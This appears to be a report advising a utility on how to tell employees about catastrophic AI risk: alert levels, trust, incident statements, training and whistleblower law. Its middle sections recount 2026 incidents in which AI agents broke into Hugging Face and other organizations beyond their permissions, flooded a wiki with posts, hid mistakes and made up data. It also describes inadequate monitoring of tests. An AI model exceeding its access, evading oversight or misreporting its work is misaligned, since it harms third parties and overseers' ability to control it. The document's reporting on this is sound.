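People can tire of a message even when it has never been a false alarm. In a 1979 experiment, the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played the same argument to students one, three or five times. Agreement rose with three hearings and fell again with five. Later work on health campaigns suggests that tired audiences either stop paying attention or start to resent the messages. A single experiment with students can't establish how many password reminders a year are too many for the utility, but it does suggest that a second reminder is usually safe.

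Governments repeated the same COVID-19 advice for two years, and "pandemic fatigue" became the common explanation for people breaking the rules. In 2021, Anna Petherick and colleagues analyzed survey answers from more than 200,000 people in 14 countries and found that during 2020 people gradually kept less distance from one another but wore masks more. If people had simply grown tired of the messages, both habits should have declined. Wearing a mask takes little effort and becomes routine, while staying away from friends gets harder each month.

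The British psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury argued that most people were still following most Covid rules in early 2021, and that many of those who broke rules lacked the money or space to follow them. So if the utility's operators stop phoning crews before they approve valve changes, managers should ask how long the calls take before concluding that operators are bored with the instruction.

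A warning that nobody acts on may also do harm. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) ran three online experiments with 3,196 people, reported in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*. In the last experiment, they placed warning banners above some pages of search results. A general warning that sources might be unreliable lowered trust in accurate results, while another banner had no detectable effect. A permanent banner about unreliable AI on the utility's intranet could likewise make staff doubt the correct instructions beneath it.

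### The colour-coded terror alert

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, the United States introduced a permanent warning level for a rare danger. The Homeland Security Advisory System had five colours: green, blue, yellow, orange and red. The national level never fell below yellow, and the government raised it to orange several times. The government used red only once, in August 2006, for flights from Britain. Aviation then stayed at orange until the system ended.

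A traveller who heard that the terrorism alert level was orange didn't know what the threat was, where it was or what to do about it. Officials found it easy to raise the level and hard to justify lowering it, since they would be blamed if an attack followed. Police forces had to respond to the higher levels, and American cities estimated in 2003 that the extra security was costing them about $70 million a week. Some people also suspected that the level was raised for political reasons. Tom Ridge, the first homeland security secretary, later wrote that colleagues had pressed for a higher level just before the 2004 election. In 2009 a task force advising the department reported that the public had little confidence in the system.

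The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the color-coded system in April 2011. An alert under the new system describes the threat, the places it affects and the steps people can take. It expires on a stated date unless the Department of Homeland Security extends it, and the department can send it only to the people concerned. The department issued no alerts in the first four years. In December 2015 it added a milder "bulletin" for general trends, and it has issued many since, some of them warning mainly that the threat remains high. Even with expiry dates, these bulletins come close to the old system's permanent yellow. Nobody has shown that the public responds better to the new system, but its alerts at least tell people what they can do.

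### Alert levels for the utility

The utility should keep standing information separate from alerts. Its single page on catastrophic AI risk is standing information, which stays on the intranet, changes when the evidence changes, and comes up in routine briefings. The utility should send an alert only when something has happened or may be about to happen and someone needs to act now. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, and the warning that came with it, would have justified a new line on the page but no alert, because no operator would have done anything differently. The break-in at Hugging Face in July would have justified an alert to the 50 IT and security staff, who could have checked the same day what the utility's own agents could reach.

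Each level needs an action, and the levels can take their names from the actions.

| Level | What sets it off | Who gets it | What they do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | A credible report of a fault or attack that could affect the agents | Operators on shift; IT and security | Operators call the crew before approving any valve change; IT looks for signs of the problem | After 72 hours, unless the security team renews it and says why |
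| Restrict | Evidence that the problem has reached the utility | The same, and crews who take work orders from agents | IT stops agents from changing pump speeds; crews confirm each work order by phone | After 24 hours, unless renewed |
| Disconnect | An agent acts outside its permissions, or an intruder gets into its accounts | All 2,000 staff | Operators run the network by hand; everyone else ignores instructions from agents | When the control-room manager reconnects the agents; reviewed every shift |

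The Check level takes a few phone calls, so its threshold can be low. Disconnect is expensive and depends on a drill that the utility hasn't held yet, so its threshold should be higher, though the rule on costs and losses may still put it well below an even chance. There is no level for "be vigilant", since employees couldn't tell whether they had done it. The end dates prevent the drift that kept the American alert level at yellow, because somebody has to give a reason for extending a warning.

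Sending alerts only to people who can act on them protects everyone else's attention, but a clerk who hears about a Restrict alert from a friend in the control room may conclude that the company hides things. The utility can post all alerts on a page that anyone may read and still send messages only to the people who need to act.

After an empty alert, the utility should explain why it was empty. Trainor and colleagues point out that nobody tells the public when a tornado warning proves false, or why. When they asked people what a false alarm was, about 41 percent described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen, and 35 percent a warning without good cause, in some cases a lie. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* also advises governments to explain mistaken alerts. *Diagnostic tool or screening programme?* recommends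 honesty from the outset, such as telling people who are asked to isolate that they might not be infected. A closing note from the utility might read:

> "The Check alert of 3 December is over. The supplier had found a flaw that let outsiders send false work orders, and has now fixed it. We looked at all 212 orders from that week and found no false ones. About one in eleven of these alerts turns out to be real. We would send this one again given the same information."

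Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment gives some support for this kind of feedback. Eighty students sorted good products from faulty ones with help from an alarm system. Those who learned after each decision whether they had been right came to trust a good system more and made better use of it. But feedback didn't stop students from relying on a poor system, so the utility also has to record how often its alerts are right, and repair or drop a detector that does badly.

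### Warnings that may go unconfirmed for years

All of this evidence comes from warnings that are soon proved right or wrong. A heart alarm is settled within seconds, and a tornado warning within the hour. A warning about AI catastrophe may go unresolved for decades, and no experiment has tested how that affects trust in the people who repeat it. The false-alarm effect could build slowly with each year that passes without a catastrophe. But people may not count those years as false alarms, because the warning gave no date, and the harm may come from message fatigue instead.

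Suppose an employee thinks the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 2 percent or 0.1 percent. After ten years without a catastrophe, the employee should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50 percent to 45 percent. If the higher figure were 10 percent a year instead, its probability should fall to 26 percent. A stronger warning should lose more credibility when nothing happens. But an employee who has heard even the 2 percent warning every January for ten years may well have stopped believing it altogether.

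The utility can prepare for this by writing down in advance what it would conclude from a quiet period. In October 2026, anonymous insiders told Axios that they expected a major AI event within a year. The utility can check that forecast in October 2027, provided somebody defines "major event" now. The Delphi panel's estimates run to September 2030. If nothing has happened by then, the utility can tell staff that the panel's higher estimates look less likely and its lower ones remain plausible.

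Near misses offer a quicker check. If specialists are right that the danger is growing, smaller incidents like the Hugging Face break-in should become more frequent or more serious before a catastrophe, although one could also happen without them. The utility could publish a yearly count of its own and other companies' incidents on the standing page. It would have to define an incident in the first year and keep that definition, since a count that rose only because more people were looking would be a false alarm.

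## Who should speak, and keeping trust when the facts change

Employees can't check a warning about AI catastrophe against events, so they have to decide whether to believe the person who gives it. This involves judging at least three things about the speaker: competence (whether they know the subject), honesty (whether they say what they really think) and care (whether they take the listener's interests seriously). In 1995 the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman used a similar division, into ability, integrity and benevolence, to explain trust inside organizations.

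Employees can trust a speaker in one respect and not in another. Operators may think the utility's head of operations knows the network perfectly but would never admit that the agents were a mistake, and that the union representative is on their side but knows little about AI. Asking employees "Do you trust the company?" won't reveal this difference, which matters because the remedy depends on it. A technical briefing can help with doubts about competence, but it won't help with staff who think managers are hiding something.

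### How easily trust is lost

In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993), 103 students rated how 45 imagined news events at a nearby nuclear plant would change their trust in its managers. Bad news lowered trust much more than good news raised it, which Slovic called the asymmetry principle. One reason is that an accident is a distinct event that makes the news, unlike ten years of safe operation. People also find bad news more believable, and those who distrust an organization avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

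If a broken promise loses three times as much trust as a kept one earns, the utility has to keep three of every four promises to keep trust from falling.

Later studies qualify the principle. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that bad news weighed more than good news. But most of the British public already disliked such food, so this may be partly because the bad news matched what people believed. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys about nuclear power and food, which found that both the kind of news and people's initial trust mattered. All these results come from questionnaires, which are a weak guide to how staff would react to a real failure.

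The same mistake can therefore have different effects in different departments. A line crew that trusts the utility may forgive a wrong alert, while billing clerks who expect redundancies may take it as proof of bad faith. Balog‐Way and colleagues advise organizations to test trust regularly before anything goes wrong, because the right approach depends on whether trust is high or low. The utility can add three questions to its staff questionnaire, asking whether each likely speaker knows the subject, tells the truth and cares about employees.

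### Trust that matches trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the aim should be for people to trust those who deserve it, which sometimes means trusting less. Managers who read about asymmetry may instead decide that they need more trust. They could probably get some just by hiring a warmer speaker, but staff would then believe more of what the company told them, including the parts that were wrong.

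A serious objection is that distrust is dangerous in an emergency. Balog‐Way and colleagues describe studies of epidemics in which people who trusted the messenger were more willing to take precautions. If an intruder got into the agents' accounts, the utility would want all 2,000 employees to follow instructions at once. But that is a reason for the utility to deserve their trust beforehand, because staff who had caught it in a false reassurance the previous month would hesitate.

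A harder problem is that the utility has to judge its own trustworthiness and will probably overrate it. It can reduce this bias by giving staff ways to check. For example, it has promised an estimate of the blackout risk and a test of manual operation by the end of March. It could list such promises on the intranet with due dates and outcomes, and announce any delay before the deadline.

The utility could also give up some control. The event that raised trust most among Slovic's students was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal authority to shut the plant down. The utility could let an elected safety representative order the agents disconnected. Managers could then no longer keep a faulty agent running to protect the savings they promised, so the utility would deserve more trust.

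### Openness that lowers acceptance

Openness can also put people off something that would be good for them. Michael Bang Petersen, Alexander Bor and colleagues (2021) tested this with COVID-19 vaccines in pre-registered experiments, for which they published their analysis plan in advance. More than 13,000 people took part, half Danish and half American, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. Some read vague, reassuring information about a vaccine, while others read a clear account of its good features or its drawbacks.

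People who read about the drawbacks were less willing to accept the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance lowered trust, made people more likely to believe conspiracy theories, and didn't make them more willing to accept the vaccine.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, 265 said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61 percent of those 265 felt that key information, such as harms and uncertainties, was missing. People who already distrust a vaccine may blame officials afterwards, so the survey can't show that poor communication caused their doubts.

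Openness has a drawback, but employers should usually be open anyway. If the utility tells its operators that they rejected 3 of the last 100 valve changes the agents recommended, some will rely on the agents less. Lower acceptance of a vaccine that works is a loss, but lower reliance on the agents may be an improvement, because the utility wants operators to rely on them only as far as their record justifies. If operators also begin to reject good recommendations, managers should show them the agents' record rather than withdraw the figure.

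The experiments don't prove that the extra trust leads to more acceptance later, since they measured trust and acceptance at about the same time. They also tested health authorities rather than employers, and most people can't resign from or sue a health authority. In the earlier experiments on uncertainty, trust in the source stayed about the same at best. So the utility shouldn't promise its directors that candour will make them popular.

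### Choosing a speaker

Employers may start with more trust than they expect. Tilo (2026), in *What's the most useful thing leaders can say amid AI uncertainty?*, reports a survey by Culture Amp, which sells employee survey software. In the survey, 80 percent of employees trusted their company to use AI responsibly, but only 58 percent thought their leaders had clearly explained how they planned to use it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 22 percent trusted their company but didn't think its leaders had explained their plans clearly. That trust may not be based on anything the company has done, and it could disappear quickly.

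Culture Amp's Amy Lavoie advises leaders to "admit the plan is unfinished, and then keep talking anyway". The advice is sensible, though Culture Amp profits when employers pay attention to staff opinion. The survey also asked about using AI responsibly, which is different from telling staff the truth about catastrophic risk.

No speaker at the utility is the best choice for every subject.

| Speaker | What they bring | Interest to declare | Best use |
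|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Can commit money and change decisions | Approved the agents and answers for the costs | Decisions, jobs and apologies |
| Line manager | Knows the team and can answer follow-up questions | Wants a calm shift and depends on senior managers for promotion | Explaining what an instruction means for this team |
| Safety officer | Understands accidents and can read the agents' log | Works for the utility and may have approved its procedures | What the agents can do and what has gone wrong |
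| Union representative | Answers to staff, not managers | May want a bargaining point over jobs | Checking a draft for what it leaves out |
| Outside scientist | Knows the research and doesn't need the utility's approval | May have a public position to defend, or a fee | Human extinction and other disputed dangers |
| AI supplier | Knows the product best | Sells it | Written answers that the utility checks |

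The communication consultants T. J. and Sandar Larkin have long argued that employees prefer to hear about change from their immediate supervisor rather than from executives. That is plausible for a new valve procedure, but a supervisor who has read one page about AI will struggle to answer a question about extinction. Supervisors need permission to say, "I don't know, but I'll find out by Thursday."

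An outside scientist knows the subject, but the choice of scientist can decide which view employees hear. Analysts who spoke to ABC News in September for *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) disagreed sharply about whether AI could escape human control and kill millions of people. Peter Slattery of MIT gives the idea some credence, while Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University thinks it gets more media hype than its likelihood justifies. If the utility can afford only one scientist, managers and the union should choose together and ask the scientist to present the opposing case too.

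A conflict of interest makes a speaker's reassurance weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the company's AI agents are safe. The manager who bought them would always call them safe if they were, and would do so 70 percent of the time if they weren't. Hearing "they're safe" from that manager should raise an employee's estimate only to 59 percent (1 / 1.7). Hearing it from an independent inspector, who would call safe agents safe 90 percent of the time and unsafe ones safe 20 percent of the time, should raise it to 82 percent (0.9 / 1.1). If the manager calls the agents unsafe, though, employees should take that very seriously, because this manager would never say so if they were safe.

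Declaring the interest isn't enough. In an experiment published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had a better view of the jar. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated even more, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. So the head of operations should declare an interest in the agents and also leave the safety assessment to someone else.

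For the page on catastrophic risk, the safety officer should present the utility's own dangers and line managers should lead the discussions. The chief executive should attend to answer for decisions. The supplier should not present.

### The reversal on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks, saying that masks were not effective at protecting the general public and that a shortage would put health workers at risk. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings in public places where people couldn't keep their distance. By then it was clear that people without symptoms could spread the virus. The World Health Organization widened its advice on masks in June.

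Changing the advice on masks was right, but the first version had combined a reasonable request about supplies with a claim about effectiveness that was much firmer than the evidence supported. Listeners could also ask why masks would protect nurses but not them. After the reversal, people could conclude either that officials had misread the science, which damages trust in their competence, or that they had hidden the truth to save masks for hospitals, which damages trust in their honesty. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist, said that worry about shortages had influenced the early advice, which made it easier to believe that officials had hidden the truth.

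Officials could have made the same request without the firm claim:

> "Hospitals are running short of masks, so please leave them for health workers. We don't yet know whether wearing one in the street would protect you or other people. We will review the evidence and update this advice by early April."

The April recommendation would then have fulfilled a promise instead of contradicting something stated as fact. More people might have bought masks in March, which is again a drawback of openness. It is hard to separate the reversal's effect on trust from everything else that happened in 2020, and people in many countries wore masks more as the year went on. Any damage to trust may have shown up more in how people received later advice than in mask wearing.

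Employers can make the same mistake about AI. If the utility's head of security had announced in July, without testing it, that "our agents could never do what OpenAI's did", finding a single open connection would have made employees doubt the company's honesty, when it could have been just a technical correction.

### How AI companies disclosed the 2026 incidents

Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that its systems had been broken into from 9 to 13 July. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company told users that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but that it didn't know which model was behind it. Hugging Face was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data, and advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords. The notice included almost everything people need from a first statement, but not when to expect the next one. Because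 the company had admitted that it didn't know the source, the later discovery of the source didn't contradict the notice.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It called its findings preliminary, added dated updates on 28 and 29 July, and promised a technical report. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported that outsiders wanted far more, including a transcript and an explanation of how the company's controls had failed.

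More came out over the next ten weeks. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) covered the technical report of 26 August. OpenAI described its changed understanding of the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. A Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026), reported the wider scale. The AI critic Gary Marcus relayed a New York Times investigation in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

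| What OpenAI said in July | What came out later | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Its security team had discovered the activity internally | Staff saw models reaching the internet in late May; after another alert on 27 June, they let the test continue | Constantin, 26 August |
| This was a security incident | The models had resorted to "misaligned" strategies, ones their makers didn't want, to solve hard tasks | OpenAI, September |
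| It was finding "a small number of cases" of models using exposed credentials on other services | OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity and was still searching its records | Deccan Chronicle, 2 October |
| It had left its usual safeguards off on purpose, to test the models' abilities | Two employees had warned executives months earlier that monitoring of tests was inadequate | Marcus, 29 September |

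The first row matters most. OpenAI's July sentence may have been literally true, but few readers would have guessed from it that the company had seen warning signs about six weeks before the attack began. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cited a Reuters report that OpenAI didn't realize its models were responsible until after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI conceded in August that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

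The figures in the third row aren't directly comparable because the later one covers a wider range of behaviour, including what OpenAI calls "agent spam", where agents post material on other people's websites. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) also reports that the company still considered the Hugging Face break-in the most severe case it had found, as it had in July.

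A second episode came to light only because outsiders found it. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts that AI agents had left on a dormant German wiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the incident, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. The company explained that it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security breach but the wiki case as misalignment, for which it had no clear reporting standard.

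So the label helped decide whether the public heard about it. A European code of practice that OpenAI has signed has a similar gap. It sets reporting deadlines of five days for a serious security breach and fifteen for serious harm, but a wiki full of unwanted posts is neither. The reports also go to officials, not the public.

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, with six reports of unexpected behaviour from the previous six months. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) describes cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. According to Dobson, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organizations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August.

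Some critics saw OpenAI's first announcement as advertising. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, objected that describing a model as "going rogue" moves the blame from the company to the machine. Both have a point about the wording, though the August report was hardly good publicity. The fairest criticism is that OpenAI quickly admitted the models were its own but was slow to explain what it had known beforehand.

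Forlini also noticed that Hugging Face quietly edited its report to make clear that another company, Modal Labs, had not itself been broken into. When a correction is unannounced, people who read the first version aren't told that it contained an error.

The line about this incident in the utility's evidence sheet is now out of date. The utility should add the earlier warning signs and the later notifications, date the change, and send it to everyone who received the original. It should also ask its supplier to agree in the contract to report any unauthorized action by an agent within a day, whether or not the action did harm and whatever the supplier calls it.

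### Statements during an incident

During an attack, an employer has to speak before it understands what is happening. Its statement can stay accurate as the facts change if it uses five headings: what we know, what we don't know, what we are doing, what you should do, and when we will speak next. The second heading protects the speaker from the mask problem, because new facts can supply information the speaker has already said was missing.

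Suppose the utility's security team finds a stranger using one of the AI agents' accounts at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday. That meets the condition for a Disconnect alert, so every employee gets a message. The table shows what the utility might send after 1, 24 and 72 hours.

| | Hour 1 (Tuesday, 10 a.m.) | Hour 24 (Wednesday, 9 a.m.) | Hour 72 (Friday, 9 a.m.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What we know | "Someone has used an AI agent's account without permission. Power and water are running normally." | "Correction: the intruder used three accounts, not one. Yesterday we had checked only the first. The intruder also changed the speed of two pumps. Operators changed them back and nobody lost water." | "The intruder got in through our supplier's connection with a stolen password. Investigators have confirmed that an AI agent did most of the work. It copied the home addresses of 340 staff. We have phoned all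 of them." |
| What we don't know | "Who it is, how they got in, whether they are using AI, and whether they have reached staff or customer records." | "Who it is and how they got in. The speed of the sign-ins suggests an automated tool, perhaps AI. We are still checking the records." | "Who was behind it. Two other utilities have seen similar sign-ins, and we don't know whether there is a connection." |
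| What we are doing | "We have disconnected every agent. Operators are running the network by hand." | "An outside security firm is examining our systems. We have told the police and our regulator, and asked other utilities what they are seeing." | "We have closed the supplier's connection. The agents will stay off until the control-room manager is satisfied that they are safe to reconnect." |
| What you should do | "Ignore any instruction from an agent. Before you start a job, phone the control room on the number printed on your badge." | "Keep doing this. Change your password at the IT desk today, in person." | "Keep confirming jobs by phone. If you are one of the 340, be careful with callers who know your address." |
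| When we will speak next | "Noon, even if we have nothing new." | "5 p.m. today, then 9 a.m. every day." | "Monday at 9 a.m., or sooner if you need to do something different." |

The first statement contains only two facts about the situation, and a manager may be tempted to add that there is "no evidence" the intruder took staff records. But an hour in, nobody has looked for any. If that sentence had gone out on Tuesday, Friday's news about the 340 employees would have made it look like a cover-up. Each item under "what we don't know" should reappear in later statements until someone answers it. The Friday column, for example, omits customer records, and a good editor would ask about them.

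The utility also waits until Friday to say that AI carried out the attack. Staff who have read about AI catastrophes may assume on Tuesday that one has begun. A supervisor can reply that the utility has found one intruder in one company's systems and is asking whether others are affected. This reply is more useful than "this isn't the big one", because nobody could know that.

The utility shouldn't publish certain details while an intruder may be reading, such as which accounts the security team is watching. It can tell staff that it is withholding some details for that reason and will release them when the investigation ends. An intruder with access to email could also send false updates, and AI tools can imitate the chief executive's voice. The utility should therefore also post each statement on a recorded phone line, and tell staff about the line long before they need it.

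The control-room manager should give the first statement, because staff need instructions from someone who knows the network. By Wednesday they will be asking who is responsible, so the chief executive should speak, with the control-room manager there to answer technical questions. On Friday the outside investigator should present the findings without the supplier, whose connection let the intruder in. If the investigator finds that someone at the utility gave a warning weeks earlier, the chief executive should announce that the same day, before a newspaper does, and protect whoever gave the warning.

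## Briefings, training and ways for employees to report concerns

The utility now has its evidence, wording and speakers. It still has to get 2,000 people to understand the message, and it has to learn from them what managers don't know. Employers that use dangerous chemicals have faced both problems before.

### The right to know about chemicals

American factory workers used to handle many chemicals labeled only with a trade name or code. In the 1970s unions and environmental groups began to campaign for a "right to know" what was in them, and some cities and states passed right-to-know laws. The federal Hazard Communication Standard followed in November 1983, but it covered only manufacturing.

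In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, leaked methyl isocyanate, a gas that destroys the lungs. The gas killed several thousand people, and most of those living nearby did not know what it was or how to protect themselves. The disaster led directly to a 1986 American law that makes companies tell local communities which dangerous chemicals they store and release. The American workers' standard was already a year old when the leak happened, though Bhopal often gets the credit for it. Regulators extended the standard to other industries in 1987, after unions had sued.

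The standard requires the manufacturer or importer to identify a chemical's hazards, label the container and write a safety data sheet, which now has 16 headings in a fixed order. An employer that only uses the chemical, such as an American water company using chlorine, has to keep the labels on, let workers read the data sheets on any shift, and train them before they start and whenever it introduces a new hazard.

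The utility could use its contract to ask its AI supplier for a similar data sheet, listing what an agent can do without approval, its known failures, how to stop it and when it was last tested. Unlike chlorine, an agent may behave differently after an update, so the sheet needs a version number and operators need new training whenever the agent changes substantially.

The standard worked better as law than as communication. In a 1993 study by Kolp and colleagues, workers who could read well understood only about 60 percent of the health and safety information on data sheets. A 2008 review by Nicol and colleagues found that many sheets were also incomplete or inaccurate. Regulators later adopted standard symbols and wording, but several studies since have found that workers recognize the skull and crossbones far more reliably than the symbol for long-term damage to health. An employer can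 therefore complete the paperwork the standard requires while its staff misunderstand the danger, especially when it is slow or invisible.

### Training that people remember

In 2006 Michael Burke and colleagues combined 95 studies of safety training, covering 20,991 workers. According to *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, they sorted the training by how much the trainees had to do. The table shows the training's effect on trainees' knowledge, and how often a randomly chosen trained worker would know more than an untrained one.

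| Training | Typical methods | Effect on knowledge (*d*) | Trained worker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least engaging | Lectures, videos, leaflets | 0.55 | 65 times in 100 |
| Moderately engaging | Feedback, interactive computer lessons | 0.74 | 70 times in 100 |
| Most engaging | Hands-on demonstration and practice | 1.46 | 85 times in 100 |

Hands-on training was almost three times as effective as lectures at teaching people facts. It also did more to reduce accidents and illness, but the results for safe behaviour were mixed. Lectures are still the most common method, according to *Tailoring Safety Training Material to Migrant Farmworkers*.

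In 2011 Burke's team followed up with an analysis of 113 studies and 24,694 workers, looking at whether the effect of training depended on how serious the hazard was. When the hazard could cause death or severe injury, hands-on training worked considerably better than less engaging training for both knowledge and behaviour. When the hazard was minor, the two worked about equally well. The researchers suggested that practice makes a serious danger feel real, and that the resulting dread motivates people to learn. Dread may help here because trainees are also practising a response, and Witte expects fear to lead to useful action under that condition.

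Most of these studies were not randomized, so workplaces more committed to safety may have chosen better training. A stricter review of randomized trials by Robson and colleagues in 2012 found strong evidence that training changes behaviour but not enough evidence that it prevents injuries. The utility should use its training hours to have operators rehearse disconnecting an agent, and explain the risk of human extinction in a conversation, because nobody can rehearse preventing it.

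Computer lessons are cheaper, but online phishing training at one American hospital system hardly reduced the number of staff who clicked on fake emails.

### What AI laws require

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, is the closest thing to a right-to-know law for staff at "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires these developers to tell certain workers about their right to report a danger, whereas the chemical standard requires employers to tell workers about the danger itself.

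The text published by AGORA calls those workers "covered employees" and defines them as "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A developer has to display a workplace notice of their rights or send it to them in writing every year. It must not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a catastrophic risk, or sign contracts that prevent such reports. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the developer has to prove with clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

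Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Anyone who makes a report gets monthly updates, and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except that no director sees a report accusing them.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. As written, the ban isn't limited to public statements, so it covers an email to staff. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation and applies only to the large developers.

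LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research group, finds several gaps. It is unclear which employees are "covered", since a court could include most people who work on security or only a small safety team. Contractors get no protection, although developers often hire them to test models. The fine for punishing a whistleblower is at most $10,000. An employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that a risk meets the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is hard to judge for a new kind of danger. LawAI notes that any employee, covered or not, can report a breach of the law itself, such as a misleading statement. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing the list of people protected.

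The law also failed to cover the break-in at Hugging Face, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. California sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026, relying on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's assurances about monitoring and secure testing misled the public, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The court hasn't ruled, but unfair competition law applies to ordinary businesses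 too, so companies that don't build AI can also get into trouble for misleading people about it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state, but Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that these reports are exempt from the public records law. California's reports are also exempt. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, and says a similar Illinois law will start in 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as a way to produce evidence for future policy, which makes informing the workforce a side effect at best.

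Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to promoting a "healthy risk culture", in which the people responsible for the largest risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". The code's suggested signs of success include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do it. Any employer could run a similar survey.

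Most employers that only use AI, including the utility, fall outside all of these rules on catastrophic risk. The closest thing to an exception is Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025 to organizations that use AI as well as those that supply it. Its original wording required them to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who work with AI have enough "AI literacy", including an awareness of the harm AI can cause. It doesn't mention catastrophes, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace it with a duty on governments to encourage such training, so European employers should check which wording is in force. General safety law still protects some reports. For example, US federal law forbids employers to punish a worker for warning that an AI agent could open a valve onto a repair crew, because that is an ordinary complaint about a workplace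 danger.

### Why reports make the message more accurate

The utility plans to tell staff that operators rejected 3 of the last 100 valve changes the agents recommended. Suppose operators also approved three wrong changes, which repair crews fixed without telling anyone. The agents would then have made six mistakes rather than three, and the operators would have caught only half of them. Whoever writes the briefing can't know this unless the crews report it, so the accuracy of a message about danger depends on what employees report.

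Fear of blame was the most common explanation for silence among the practitioners whom Chernov and colleagues interviewed. Employees in less dangerous industries have similar fears. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees for a 2003 paper, and 85 percent recalled at least one occasion when they couldn't raise an important concern with their bosses. Many feared being seen as troublemakers, and some thought that speaking up would change nothing. Operators who work with AI may also feel unqualified to complain if they can't explain why an agent's advice looked odd. The utility should therefore ask them for observations, such as "It recommended valve 14 twice in an hour," and leave the diagnosis to the security team.

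Aviation offers a good model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes from pilots and others. NASA removes their names and has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly. At the utility, the safety officer and the elected safety representative could receive reports together, but the head of operations, who bought the agents, should not. In a control room with five people on shift, a detail such as "Tuesday night, valve 14" may identify the writer. The safety officer can remove such details before passing a report on, and a case number would let the writer check for replies without giving a name.

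Managers shouldn't be alarmed if reports then increase. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied hospital teams and found that better-led teams recorded more medication errors, apparently because their nurses felt safer admitting them. If managers set a target of fewer reports, employees will report less, regardless of how the AI agents behave.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The two sides give different reasons.

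OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company calls this a "breach of trust" and insists that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not publicly identified the information involved.

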